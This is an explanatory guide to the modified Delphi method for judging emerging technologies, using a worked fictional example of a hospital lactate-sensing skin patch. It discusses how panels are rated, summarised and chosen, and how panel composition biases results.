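# The modified Delphi method for judging emerging technologies: choosing the experts and the limits of small panels

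## How a modified Delphi study works

The Delphi method is a way of collecting expert judgement. Organisers question a panel anonymously in two or more rounds, and between rounds they send every member a summary of the group's answers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation, developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s, at first for military forecasting. The name comes from the ancient Greek oracle at Delphi. Researchers in business, education and the social sciences took up the method in the 1970s, and since the 1980s it has been used most in medicine, according to Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, a manual that draws on more than 40 of their team's Delphi studies.

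A modified Delphi study changes the classical Delphi procedure, for example by adding a meeting or by starting from a prepared list of statements. Organisers often choose one when a technology is so new that few people have published anything about it. Eisbernd gives the reasoning in *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department*, a US Air Force college paper from the 1970s, which repeats a rule from one of the method's inventors that forecasters should turn to experts whenever the data are too thin for a quantitative method. Eisbernd adds that reliable data cannot exist where circumstances change fast or the forecast reaches far ahead.

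The people who answer the questionnaires are panellists, and each statement or question that they rate is an item.

### The four features

The inventors of the Delphi method wanted to improve on committees. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, an early RAND description, lists the problems that arise when experts meet in person: one persuasive person dominates, members want the group's approval, and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have already voiced in public. Khodyakov and colleagues identify four features of the classical Delphi method, each of which addresses some part of these problems.

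Panellists do not know who gave which answer, so a famous name adds no weight to an argument, and a panellist can voice an unpopular view or change position without embarrassment. The organisers know who answered what because they have to remind each panellist of their earlier ratings. But anonymity also means that a panellist who reads that a device "fails in the cold" cannot tell whether the writer has tested fifty of them or is guessing.

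Panellists also answer the same questions more than once, so they can consider points they had overlooked and rethink their answers without the time pressure of a meeting. A study needs at least two rounds. Published studies have used two to seven, but Khodyakov and colleagues find that two or three are generally enough, because longer studies lose panellists and encourage what they call forced consensus, in which people with a minority view give way just to finish the study.

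Between rounds, the organisers send the panel a summary of ratings and reasons, called controlled feedback. This replaces open discussion, much of which may have little to do with the question. But the organisers choose which reasons to pass on and how to word them. Harold Sackman, a RAND researcher who examined about 150 Delphi studies, thought this a serious flaw. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) described the results that organisers reported as agreement as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

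The last feature is the statistical summary. The organisers compute the group's answer from the individual ones, so the panel does not have to negotiate a form of words as a committee does. Every panellist counts equally unless the organisers decide to weight them. The usual measure of the group's position is the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. It is usually accompanied by the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers and indicates how far apart the panellists are.

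Early RAND writers counted three features rather than four. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, treats the repeated rounds as part of controlled feedback, but the difference is unimportant. Dalkey also reports that in most cases a wide spread of first answers narrows with every round, which made the method attractive. However, answers can converge without becoming more accurate, and the first Delphi study shows why convergence is easy to confuse with accuracy.

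### The first study

In 1951 RAND finished a secret study of how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer consulted seven experts: four economists, a physical-vulnerability specialist, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The experts had to choose industrial targets as a Soviet planner would and estimate how many bombs would cut munitions output by a stated amount. According to Mukherjee (2017), *Making a risky decision without data to guide you*, the bombs were to be 20 kilotons, roughly the size of those dropped on Japan, and output was to fall to a quarter of its current level. The experts received production figures and the locations of the targets.

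The study stayed secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer published it in a journal in 1963 as *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. According to the abstract, the aim was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

The organisers sent the experts five questionnaires, about a week apart. Answers to the first ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, with a median of 200. The organisers then interviewed each expert and asked for the reasoning behind the estimate, industry by industry. They interviewed everyone again after the third questionnaire to clear up ambiguities. By the fifth, the answers ranged from 167 to 360 and the median had risen to 276.

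Those figures come from later retellings, which differ slightly. heise online's *Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* gives the top of the final range as 367 in one place and 360 in another, while Mukherjee gives 360. Brown, writing at RAND in the 1960s, puts the ratio of the largest answer to the smallest at about 100 to 1 in the first round and about 3 to 1 in the last. The first ratio fits the figures above, but the second does not, since 360 divided by 167 is about 2.2. In all of these versions, the range of answers narrowed sharply between the first round and the last.

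Using the median rather than the mean mattered a good deal with only seven experts. In the first round, the lowest answer was 50, the median was 200, and one expert answered 5,000. That one answer would have pushed the mean above 800, more than four times the median, whatever the other experts wrote. It did not have this effect on the median, which doesn't depend on how far the highest answer is from the rest.

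Brown also reports that the seven experts' target lists were quite distinct, with only the steel industry in common. The panel had roughly agreed on how many bombs but still disagreed about what to bomb. Anyone who saw only the final range would have thought the consensus was firmer than it was. The organisers knew about the disagreement because they had asked for reasons as well as numbers. Nobody could check the estimate itself. Mukherjee adds that a week between questionnaires gave the experts time to talk to each other, and that they might have converged on an estimate that was completely wrong.

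### What "modified" means

The term has no single meaning, and the trouble is an old one. By 1974 Sackman could find no definition of the Delphi method that everyone accepted, and noted that some variants had moved a long way from RAND's procedure. In the 1970s "modified Delphi" usually meant an anonymous ranking followed by a meeting, which RAND also described as a modified nominal group technique. (The nominal group technique is a structured meeting in which people write ideas alone, share them in turn, discuss them and vote privately.)

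In medicine the term often means one particular procedure, the RAND/UCLA method, which researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the 1980s to find out which treatments doctors were overusing or underusing. Khodyakov and colleagues list five changes that it made to the classical Delphi method:

- It fixes the number of rounds in advance.
- It adds a face-to-face discussion, with an experienced moderator, between two rounds of rating.
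- It limits the panel to between 9 and 18 experts from different specialties.
- It uses a rating scale from 1 to 9, with a tested measure of consensus to go with it.
- It requires a review of the evidence before the first rating, which takes the place of the open questions that usually begin a classical study.

*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out the most detailed procedure for any modified Delphi. The organisers first review the literature, and should allow at least six months of total effort for this if no earlier review exists. Meanwhile, clinicians draw up a list of imaginary patients, sorted by symptoms, history and test results. These lists have ranged from about 200 entries to over 3,000. Each panellist then works alone at home, rating the treatment for every entry from 1 (expected harm greatly outweighs benefit) to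 9 (expected benefit greatly outweighs harm).

The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member brings a sheet that shows how everyone rated each entry but identifies only that member's own ratings. The panel concentrates on the entries where ratings differ, and may reword unclear entries or definitions. Then everyone rates the entries again, privately. A treatment is classed as appropriate for that kind of patient if its median rating is from 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is from 1 to 3, and uncertain if it is in between. An entry on which the panel disagrees is also classed as uncertain, whatever its median. In some studies, members rate a third time, by post, whether the appropriate treatments are also necessary.

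Nobody pushes the panel towards agreement. Fitch and colleagues object to the common description of the procedure as a consensus method, because its purpose is to detect whether experts agree. The panel meets to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by tiredness or a misread question. This is also a good reason to meet when judging technologies, since people who rate a new device often have different devices in mind.

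Other parts of the RAND/UCLA method are poorly suited to emerging technologies. A rating of 5 can mean that benefit and harm are about equal, or that the panellist cannot judge. The second meaning may be rare for an established operation, but it could be the most common for a technology with only a handful of published papers. The method also extends existing evidence to cases that the evidence does not quite cover. Fitch and colleagues expect panels to be less reliable where that evidence is weak, and a really new technology has very little of it.

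Outside medicine, and often inside it, authors use "modified" far more loosely. They may send panellists a dossier beforehand, hold a meeting before, during or after the ratings, add focus groups (moderated discussions that researchers analyse for themes rather than votes), or change the wording of items between rounds. Others move the survey online, where, as Cuhls notes, most Delphi surveys now take place. A real-time Delphi has no rounds. Panellists log in when they like, see the group's current answers, and revise their own as often as they wish. ExpertLens, an online system that RAND built, keeps the rounds but adds an anonymous or partly anonymous discussion board between them.

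Readers therefore learn almost nothing from the label. It is more useful to ask which of the four features a study kept. In a real-time Delphi, the feedback panellists see depends on when they log in. Panellists who meet lose their anonymity, and RAND's own authors disagree about how much that matters. Fitch and colleagues think a good moderator can largely control the bias that the method's inventors feared. Khodyakov and colleagues, writing two decades later, still warn that face-to-face and video meetings are vulnerable to dominant personalities and groupthink, and they present online discussion boards as a way to avoid the problem.

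The policy Delphi, a variant that goes back to work by Murray Turoff around 1970, is designed to bring out disagreement. Its organisers deliberately recruit up to about 50 people with opposed and even extreme views. Panellists propose policy options, then rate each for importance, desirability and feasibility, along with their confidence in their own judgement. They can also suggest new wording, which may become a new option in the next round. While a classical study aims to narrow the spread of answers, a policy Delphi can succeed even if the panel ends evenly split, provided that the organisers can explain what the split is about. A closely related method, the dissensus Delphi, concentrates on mapping the disagreements.

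Someone studying the opportunities and limitations of a new technology usually wants both a list of points experts agree on and a clear account of where they disagree.

### From open questions to a list of items

The RAND/UCLA method drops the open questions because the list of issues to rate comes from the literature. Where there is hardly any literature, the panel has to answer open questions first to produce that list.

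In a fictional example, a group of hospitals is considering a skin patch that continuously estimates a patient's lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. There are a few laboratory papers on the patch but no trials. The study's organisers recruit seven people who between them know the sensor, the wards and the regulations.

The organisers begin with a short summary of what is known. Fitch and colleagues rank medical evidence from large randomised trials down to series of consecutive cases, and an honest summary for this patch would have no evidence at most of those levels. The organisers must also decide when to send the summary. Sending it before the opening round puts everybody on the same footing, which helps a mixed panel, but it also steers them towards issues that somebody has already written about. The organisers should then try the questionnaire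 on a few people who resemble the panellists. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend such a pilot for every study and prefer that members of the research team stay off the panel.

In the first round, the panellists answer a few broad questions in their own words: what could a ward do with this patch that it cannot do now, what would make the patch useless or harmful, and what would have to change in the hospital first? They must give a reason for each answer, because the organisers will later have to decide whether similar remarks mean the same thing.

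Suppose the seven panellists send back 42 remarks. The organisers then code them, which means sorting them into opportunities and limitations. Some remarks contain both, such as "Doctors could spot deterioration hours earlier, if anyone trusts the readings." The organisers should split these, since a panellist might accept one half and reject the other. Having two people code the remarks separately and then compare results takes little extra work and makes the coding less dependent on one person's interpretation.

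Merging duplicate answers takes judgement. Suppose three panellists write "alarm fatigue", "nurses will switch it off" and "too many false readings". All three are about alarms, but the organisers merge only the first two, which are predictions about staff. They keep the third separate because it is a claim about the sensor, and someone could easily believe that the sensor will often be wrong and that staff will cope. The organisers also keep remarks that only one person made, because at this stage the number of people who mention a point is a poor guide to its importance.

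Readers of a finished study seldom see any of this. Sackman wanted every Delphi study to be asked, among other things, how large the original pool of items was, where the items came from, and how the organisers cut them down. A table linking each of the 42 remarks to its final item would answer these questions. It is also sensible to let the panellists check the list before they rate it, since only they know what they meant.

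### Rating, feedback and rating again

The list now has, say, 24 items, and the panellists give each one two ratings, one for how likely it is and one for how much it would matter. Eisbernd separates forecasts, which can eventually be checked against the facts, from value judgements, which depend on each person's criteria. Likelihood ratings are forecasts, and importance ratings are value judgements. A single combined score could give the same rating to an unlikely disaster and a minor problem that is certain to occur, though a hospital would need to respond to them differently.

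Panellists can usefully rate how likely something is only if the statement gives a definite event and a time limit. "Within two years of a hospital adopting the patch, ward staff will routinely ignore its alarms" is therefore better than "Alarm fatigue is a risk", though "routinely" still needs a definition. Panels commonly use a scale from 1 to 9, with labels at the two ends. Khodyakov and colleagues caution that nine points may be finer than some questions need, that the choice of scale can affect whether a panel appears to agree, and that rating every item on many criteria tires panellists. With a separate "cannot judge" box, panellists who could not judge an item would not need to give it a middle score.

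After the first rating, the organisers prepare the feedback. For each item, a panellist sees the group's ratings, their own rating, and a summary of the reasons people gave. On a panel of seven, the organisers need to edit the reasons carefully so that they don't reveal who gave them. If the panel has only one nurse, the comment "on my ward we silence these" identifies that nurse.

Organisers can choose how hard to press panellists who give unusual answers. In the RAND procedure described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), panellists whose answers fell outside the interquartile range had to defend or reconsider them. This rule draws out arguments that the majority may not have heard. However, only the dissenters have to justify their answers, and a busy panellist can avoid doing so by moving an answer a point or two towards the middle.

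Brown describes a more even-handed version, using a forecast of the world's population in 2000 as the example. In the first round, panellists give a number. In the second, they see the median and interquartile range, can revise their estimates, and explain them. Those with low estimates pointed to birth control and rising prosperity, and those with high ones to medical advances and better farming. In the third round, panellists criticise one another's reasons, and in the fourth they read the counter-arguments and give a final number. This is a lot of work for one question, and no one could do it for 24 items. Most modern studies collect the reasons along with the first rating, which removes a round or two.

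Brown's panellists could also ask for facts, such as the current growth rate, and an organiser would look them up and circulate them. This seems well worth copying for a technology with little published research, because finding the manufacturer's test results settles some disagreements.

Brown also had panellists score their own competence on each question from 1 to 4. Some later studies have used similar ratings to give more weight to confident people's answers, but Khodyakov and colleagues cite research in which weighting by self-reported confidence made the results less accurate.

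### One item through two ratings

Here is how the seven fictional panellists rate the likelihood that ward staff will routinely ignore the patch's alarms, from 1 (almost certainly not) to 9 (almost certainly).

| Panellist | First rating | Reason given | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor engineer | 2 | The next version's software will remove most false alarms | 2 |
| Hospital buyer | 4 | Training will deal with it | 7 |
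| Lactate researcher | 5 | Has never worked on a ward and cannot really say | 6 |
| Ward doctor | 6 | It depends on how many patients wear one | 7 |
| Device regulator | 7 | Similar monitors have had this problem | 7 |
| Safety researcher | 8 | Staff stop responding when most alarms are false | 8 |
| Intensive-care nurse | 9 | Nurses already silence the noisiest monitors | 8 |

In order, the first ratings are 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The median is the fourth of the seven, which is 6. The interquartile range runs from the middle of the three ratings below the median to the middle of the three above it. The middle of 2, 4 and 5 is 4, and the middle of 7, 8 and 9 is 8, so the range is 4 to 8, a width of 4 points.

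Some software finds the quartiles by a different rule, which here amounts to counting the median in both halves. That rule gives quartiles of 4.5 and 7.5, an interquartile range of 3. With a few hundred answers the two rules give nearly the same result, but with seven they can differ by a whole point on a nine-point scale. A study that treats a narrow interquartile range as a sign of agreement has to state which rule it uses.

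The panellists then read one another's reasons and rate again. The buyer, who had not known that nurses already silence monitors, moves from 4 to 7. The researcher and the doctor each go up by one, and the nurse comes down by one. The second ratings, in order, are 2, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The median has risen to 7, and the interquartile range, by the first rule, now runs from 6 to 8, half its previous width.

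Five of the seven panellists (71 per cent) now rate the item 7 or higher. Whether that counts as agreement depends on the consensus threshold, the share of the panel that must agree. The item passes at a threshold of 70 per cent but fails at 75 per cent, so the threshold should be set before anybody sees the data.

The engineer's rating has not changed. The interquartile range leaves out the highest and lowest ratings, so a study that printed only "median 7, interquartile range 6 to 8" would not show that one of the seven panellists thinks the whole worry is misplaced. Sackman asked whether it was misleading to publish interquartile ranges without the full spread, and for a panel this small it clearly is. The engineer may be too optimistic about a system they built, or may be the only panellist who has seen the new software. The ratings cannot show which is true, but a bench test of the new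 version's false-alarm rate might. The hospitals will know to ask for that test only if the organisers print the engineer's reason for dissenting beside the median.

The second ratings also don't show why panellists changed their answers. The buyer had learned a fact, but the researcher, who could not judge the first time, may simply have moved towards the others' ratings. Asking everyone who changes a rating to explain why, as Brown's procedure allowed, helps distinguish these two reasons. A single re-rating also can't establish stability, which is measured by how little the answers change from one round to the next. Four of the seven panellists changed their ratings here, and without a third round we can't tell whether they would have changed them again.

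When the organisers write up all 24 items, they need to take the most care with those whose median is near the middle of the scale. Seven ratings of 5 have a median of 5, but so do three ratings of 1, one of 5 and three of 9. The RAND/UCLA method would class both items as uncertain, which is reasonable when the aim is to decide whether an operation is appropriate. For a new technology, the difference matters, because the first item has seven unsure experts and the second has two groups who are each nearly sure that the other is wrong. The organisers can show this difference by printing all seven ratings, which takes one line per item.

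### When to use the method

Khodyakov and colleagues recommend the Delphi method for questions about the future where expert opinion is the only evidence, and for finding out where a varied panel agrees and disagrees on complex issues with no right or wrong answer. They advise against it when the evidence is already strong, when the answer requires a large, representative sample, or when the question is how people feel about something that has already happened. For example, they recommend a survey to learn what people think of a government policy already in force, but say a Delphi study may be suitable for judging whether a proposed policy could be in place within three years.

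Another drawback is the demands on panellists. Each round usually stays open for one to eight weeks, the questions repeat, and it is not rare for half the panel or more to drop out. A study that began with seven people would then finish with three or four. To limit this problem, researchers can invite more people than the study needs, keep the questionnaire short and choose panellists who care about the subject. Someone who needs an answer by the end of the month, or who can get only an hour of each expert's time, should probably interview the experts instead.

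Sackman went much further and advised institutions to stop using the conventional Delphi method until somebody had validated it experimentally. Hundreds of Delphi studies had appeared by then, but almost no critical literature examined whether the method worked. The central complaint was that organisers rarely tied their questions to outcomes that anyone could verify independently. The patch panel can't answer this objection for its importance ratings, but it can for its likelihood ratings if the organisers wrote a date and a definite event into each item. Somebody could then count the unanswered alarms on the wards after two years of use.

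## How panellists are chosen, and how the choice changes the result

Delphi organisers choose panellists for what they know, which is called purposive selection, and the results depend heavily on whom they choose. In the second round on the lactate patch, the sensor engineer rated the alarm item 2, while everyone else rated it 6 or higher. With a different engineer, or none, the panel might have looked nearly unanimous.

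Purposive selection also limits what a panel's percentages can show. A pollster draws names at random, so everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, and the pollster can use that chance to calculate a margin of error. The organisers of the patch panel chose the intensive-care nurse for what the nurse knew about alarms, so nobody could say what chance the nurse had of being selected. When five of the seven panellists (71 per cent) expect staff to ignore the alarms, it doesn't follow that about 71 per cent of all experts would expect the same. Okoli and Pawlowski (2004), in *The Delphi Method as a Research Tool*, openly accept this limit and treat a Delphi panel as a way for qualified people to reach a group decision, with no claim to represent any population.

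Khodyakov and colleagues think a random draw can help when more suitable people volunteer than the panel needs. *Evaluating the Quality of Colorectal Cancer Care* describes a German panel on bowel cancer whose organisers received 77 applications. They chose 14 people by criteria they had fixed beforehand, and drew lots only between equally qualified candidates.

### The usual criteria

There is no agreed test of who counts as an expert. Baker, Lovell and Harris (2006) complained in *How expert are the experts?* that the literature hardly discussed how to define one, and Furtado, Coelho and colleagues (2024) reported in *Delphi Technique on Nursing Competence Studies* that there were still no standard criteria. In practice, organisers look at publications, years of practice, job, direct use of the technology and recommendations from colleagues, and they check for conflicts of interest. These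 criteria work tolerably in an established field but less well when the technology is only a year or two old.

When only a handful of papers exist on the patch, a literature search mostly finds the people who invented it. *The Quality of Expertise*, an economics paper, gives a reason to expect such people to be too optimistic. Suppose that researchers' guesses about how fruitful a question will be are right on average, with some too high and some too low. Those who guess high work on the question, and the others work on something else. The people who publish on it are then over-optimistic as a group, even though the profession as a whole was not and nobody has been dishonest.

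No one has long experience with a patch that is only two years old, so organisers have to count years in a neighbouring field. Long practice does not guarantee skill, even at a familiar task. The Psychonomic Society's *When experience does not lead to expertise* describes a test in which notaries compared faces with identity documents. The notaries had between 2 and 48 years' experience, and those with more were no more accurate. Presumably they have little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they seldom find out that they have accepted the wrong person. People who work near a new technology have also had little chance to learn from its failures.

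A job title shows what someone is responsible for, which may differ from what they know. A head of nursing, for example, may not have silenced an alarm in ten years. The most relevant job may also not exist yet, since no hospital employs anyone to watch patch readings.

Early users' experience of a technology may be a poor guide to how it would work on an ordinary ward at night, even though direct use seems the best criterion for choosing panellists. There are few early users, and the manufacturer often chose them, trained them and kept an engineer on call.

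People tend to nominate friends and former colleagues, and in a very young field most of the candidates may have trained in the same two laboratories. The usual eligibility criteria listed by Furtado and colleagues also include a willingness to revise one's judgement to reach consensus. This is a bad criterion because it selects people who are inclined to agree, so the consensus that organisers report will partly be a result of how they chose the panel.

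A strict ban on conflicts of interest would remove the sensor engineer, and probably most of the other people who have handled the patch. The German organisers instead required every member to declare conflicts in writing. That seems the better rule for a new technology, combined with a limit on how many seats people with a financial stake can hold. Interests can also make panellists more critical. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments*, found that people whose work was subject to performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. Nurses whose response times the patch would record might have a similar reason to dislike it.

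### Okoli and Pawlowski's procedure

Okoli and Pawlowski adapted their five steps from earlier guidance on the nominal group technique. Their example is a planned study of what would help electronic commerce spread in sub-Saharan Africa.

1. The organisers draw up a worksheet of the kinds of expertise they need, with separate columns for disciplines or skills, organisations, and literature. They write down no names at this stage, because people who start with names tend to forget whole classes of expert. The example has four classes: academics, practitioners, government officials and officials of non-governmental organisations.
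2. They fill in names under each heading. They begin with their own contacts, but then work through journals, directories and professional bodies, since anyone's contacts are a biased list.
3. They write to the people on the list and ask who else should be on it. They don't invite anybody yet. They collect biographical details, such as papers published and years in post, and record who recommended whom. Okoli and Pawlowski expected to have about 200 names by the end of this step.
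4. They sort the names into one list for each class, and a person with two roles can appear twice. Each member of the research team ranks every list alone, with ties allowed, and the team then reconciles the rankings.
5. They invite people from the top of each list downwards until the panel is full. The target in the example is 18 people for each of four panels, with a minimum of 10, and at least half of each panel must have worked in the region.

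Okoli and Pawlowski say the procedure will ensure that organisers find and invite the most qualified experts available. However, they wrote it up as a research proposal and did not test whether the highest-ranked experts judged any better than those ranked lower. The worksheet is the most valuable part, and it doesn't depend on the ranking. It makes organisers decide what the panel needs to know before they consider whom to invite.

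### Filling seven seats

For the fictional patch, the research team might list ten kinds of knowledge and find 76 people.

| Kind of knowledge | Where the team looks | Names found | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor design | Engineering papers and patents | 9 | 1 |
| Lactate in the body | Medical journals | 12 | 1 |
| Ward medicine | Hospital staff lists | 14 | 1 |
| Nursing | Nursing associations | 11 | 1 |
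| Patient safety and alarms | Safety conferences | 5 | 1 |
| Device regulation | The regulator | 4 | 1 |
| Hospital purchasing | Buying departments | 6 | 1 |
| Hospital computing | Computing departments | 5 | 0 |
| Trial statistics | Medical journals | 7 | 0 |
| Being a patient | Patients' associations | 3 | 0 |

The panel has one seat for each of seven kinds of knowledge and none for the other three. Okoli and Pawlowski's separate panels are not feasible, because ten panels of at least 10 people each would need at least 100 panellists.

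Nominations can favour one profession over another. Suppose the hospitals have far more nurses than engineers, but the top-ranked engineer suggests four more engineers, three of them former colleagues, and the nurses suggest nobody. Because the team recorded who recommended whom, it can see what happened and go back to the nursing associations for more names.

The ranking causes a less obvious problem. One of the 11 nurses ranks first because of published papers on alarms, but that nurse works in intensive care. The patch is for ordinary wards, where one nurse looks after many more patients, so the panel still has no ward nurse. Anyone who read "nursing: 1" in a finished report would miss this, so organisers should describe each panellist's actual work, as far as anonymity allows.

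Leaving groups off the panel matters most in the opening round. Patients might have mentioned itching or lost sleep, and computing staff might have asked whether the readings would reach the patient's record. If nobody proposes these points, they never become items, and re-rating cannot add them. An easy remedy is to put the open questions to all 76 people and have only the seven panellists rate the items. The team could also look for people who cover two rows, such as a former ward nurse who now runs a hospital's computer systems.

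Organisers of larger panels often use quotas. For its nine-member medical panels, RAND picks five academics and four practising clinicians so that no specialty dominates, according to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*. *The impact of patient preferences and costs* describes two panels on spinal manipulation whose organisers recruited some clinicians who used the treatment and some who did not. The same split would be useful for any new device that already has a few users, although on a seven-member panel it leaves fewer places for people with other knowledge the panel needs.

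### Similar or mixed panels

Okoli and Pawlowski put each class of expert on its own panel because they wanted reasonable agreement, and similar people agree more easily. Separate panels also let the organisers compare groups. If officials rank electricity supply first and traders rank it tenth, a single blended list would hide a difference that a government would want to know about. Status may also affect how panellists answer. Khodyakov and colleagues cite research suggesting that laypeople on mixed panels tend to move towards the experts, while experts are more likely to change their answers on all-expert panels.

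Agreement among similar panellists is easy to reach, so it is weak evidence that they are right. Seven sensor engineers might agree at once that software will fix the false alarms, and they could all be wrong for the same reason. On a mixed panel, one member can know what another has missed, and people outside the study are more likely to accept the panel's findings. The drawback is that a panel with opposed views may never reach a compromise. That is a serious problem for someone writing a clinical guideline, but much less of one in a study of a new technology, which should report disagreements anyway.

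It is also unclear who persuades whom. Macefield (2013), in *Core outcome set development*, randomised the feedback that panellists received and found only small differences in average scores, with a trend towards health professionals following the patients. This is roughly the opposite of laypeople deferring to experts. Khodyakov and colleagues think the effect depends on the topic, and that people change their answers more on questions of preference where several options are reasonable.

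Okoli and Pawlowski suggest a sensible compromise between mixed and separate panels. All the experts answer the opening round together, because research on group decisions suggests that mixed groups are more creative. They separate by class of expert only when they start to choose and rank. Dividing a panel of seven this way would leave groups of only three and four people, but its organisers can still print each panellist's type of work beside their ratings, if the panellists consent.

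According to Khodyakov and colleagues, Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, argued in 1949 that "extreme specialists" may not make the best panellists, and preferred people with broad expertise who could take in the bigger picture. The advice suits a small panel, since one such person can assess several rows of the worksheet. But some questions about a new technology are narrow. If the patch's readings drift when the wearer sweats, perhaps only a few chemists know by how much. The organisers could ask one of those chemists for the figure and circulate it to the panel, without giving a narrow specialist a vote on hospital staffing.

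### Panels whose make-up changed the ratings

Most of the evidence on composition comes from medicine, where researchers can compare doctors who perform a procedure with doctors who don't. Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, compared ratings within a nine-member RAND panel that had judged surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Three members were vascular surgeons, whose specialty performs the operation, and six were other doctors. Across 782 types of case, the surgeons rated the appropriateness of surgery 5.1 on average on the nine-point scale, and the others rated it 4.5. The panel rated whether surgery was necessary for 221 types of case, and the averages were 6.8 for the surgeons and 5.8 for the others.

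The gap was present in the panel's final ratings, but the panel's summary scores didn't show it. Herrin and colleagues concluded that the gap explained why the panel's results differed so markedly from the recommendations of the surgeons' own societies. Their study can't show whether the surgeons overvalued their operation or understood it better.

The gap is also fairly small. If it held on a panel of seven non-surgeons, replacing one with a surgeon would raise the average rating by less than a tenth of a point (0.6 divided by 7), and replacing all seven would raise it by 0.6. But the gap is between averages over hundreds of cases, and it may have been much wider on particular cases. When a panel's median is close to a cut-off, changing one panellist can change the verdict.

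Coulter (1995), in *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels*, compared a panel of nine chiropractors with a nine-member panel of chiropractors and medical doctors. Both rated spinal manipulation for low back pain, in studies that RAND ran in 1990 and 1991. The all-chiropractor panel called manipulation appropriate more often than the mixed panel did, although both called it inappropriate more often than appropriate. Because there was only one panel of each kind, some of the difference could come from the individual panellists rather than their professions.

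The best-designed of these studies is an English experiment by Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*. It analysed data from 346 people in 20 groups, some made up only of general practitioners (GPs) and some that also included mental health professionals. Everyone rated three talking therapies and antidepressants as treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain, using a questionnaire with 64 scenarios. Sixteen groups met between their two ratings, and four worked only by post.

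Much of the earlier research treated all ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. When three surgeons each rate 782 cases, the 2,346 ratings come from only three people, and ratings from the same surgeon tend to be similar. In this experiment, Carpenter and colleagues avoided the problem by using a model that separates variation between people from variation between scenarios.

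Profession had the largest effect, and its direction depended on the treatment. In the model, GPs' first ratings of cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome were about 1.2 points lower than those of mental health professionals, while their first ratings of antidepressants were about 0.3 points higher. Age and sex had smaller effects.

After feedback, panellists' second ratings moved towards the group's median by about 0.3 of a point for each point by which their first ratings had differed from it. A person who started three points away therefore ended about two points away. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency, since people who give an unusual rating once often give a more usual one the next time. Either way, most of the initial difference remained, so organisers can't count on feedback to correct a lopsided choice of panellists.

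Hutchings and Raine's review of 22 comparisons of people within groups and 30 comparisons between groups also found that those who perform a procedure tend to stress its appropriateness. It found no clear pattern by country, and little general evidence that any characteristic other than specialty mattered. Hutchings and Raine prefer groups from several specialties because they can take account of a wider range of opinion, but this doesn't establish whether mixed groups are more often correct.

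These numbers may not hold for new technologies, because the doctors were rating treatments with a track record. If anything, the effect of profession could be larger for a device like the patch, where there is less evidence to constrain panellists' preferences.

### Whether recognised experts judge better

Organisers work hard to recruit eminent people, but the evidence that eminence helps is poor. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts' opinions of one another were consistent, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did well. This casts doubt on nomination as a criterion, because ten colleagues who recommend the same person may only be repeating a shared reputation.

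Burgman drew a similar lesson from a later project with the US intelligence service, in which five groups worked independently. In *When experts get it spectacularly wrong*, published in the University of Melbourne magazine Pursuit, he says that experience, publications, memberships and status are "no guide to a person's ability to predict or judge an unknown fact".

When academics forecast the results of a behavioural experiment, full professors were no more accurate than PhD students, and heavily cited researchers were no more accurate than others, according to Slate Star Codex Abridged, a site that condenses posts from the blog Slate Star Codex. The experts' numerical estimates were closer to the truth than those of non-experts, but the experts were no better at ranking the outcomes. Many Delphi studies ask panellists to rank items by priority, which is closer to the task on which expertise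 made no difference.

Specialists may be too optimistic when they forecast technology in their own field. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used a German technology Delphi from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998, in which panellists rated their own knowledge of each topic. The higher they rated their expertise, the more optimistic they were. Among those with the highest self-ratings, panellists in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy argues that specialists are personally involved and underestimate how hard it is to get a technology working and into use. Few of the forecasts can have come due by 2002, so the finding presumably rests more on comparing groups of panellists than on checking forecasts against what happened.

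Tichy recommends mixing experts of different grades and affiliations, and counts this mixture as an advantage of Delphi studies over small panels of specialists. A seven-person Delphi study can easily be such a panel itself, and the patch panel risks becoming one if the team fills its seats from the top of each list.

Knowledge of the technology is still useful. Someone who has never seen a lactate sensor can't report that it drifts, and the opening round depends on such reports. *Who is an expert for foresight?* (2020) contrasts decision researchers, who are suspicious of expertise, with people who run foresight studies, who often don't question it. The two groups may partly have different tasks in mind, with the first judging probabilities and the second noticing possibilities. For a small panel, it is reasonable to require enough knowledge to understand the questions, and beyond that to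 choose for variety rather than rank. Organisers who want to know who forecasts well can score candidates on test questions with known answers.

### Refusals and dropout

Even when people are invited at random, a panel includes only those who agree to take part, and they may be few. Carpenter and colleagues invited GPs from random national samples and mental health professionals from lists of specialists. For the postal groups, 7.2 per cent of the GPs and 16.8 per cent of the mental health professionals took part. The figures for the groups that met were lower, at 5.8 and 15.5 per cent, but the organisers accepted only the first 14 people to reply for each of these groups, so some of those who did not take part may have been willing. If enthusiasts for a technology are more willing to give up an evening to discuss it, the panel will favour their views before the rating starts.

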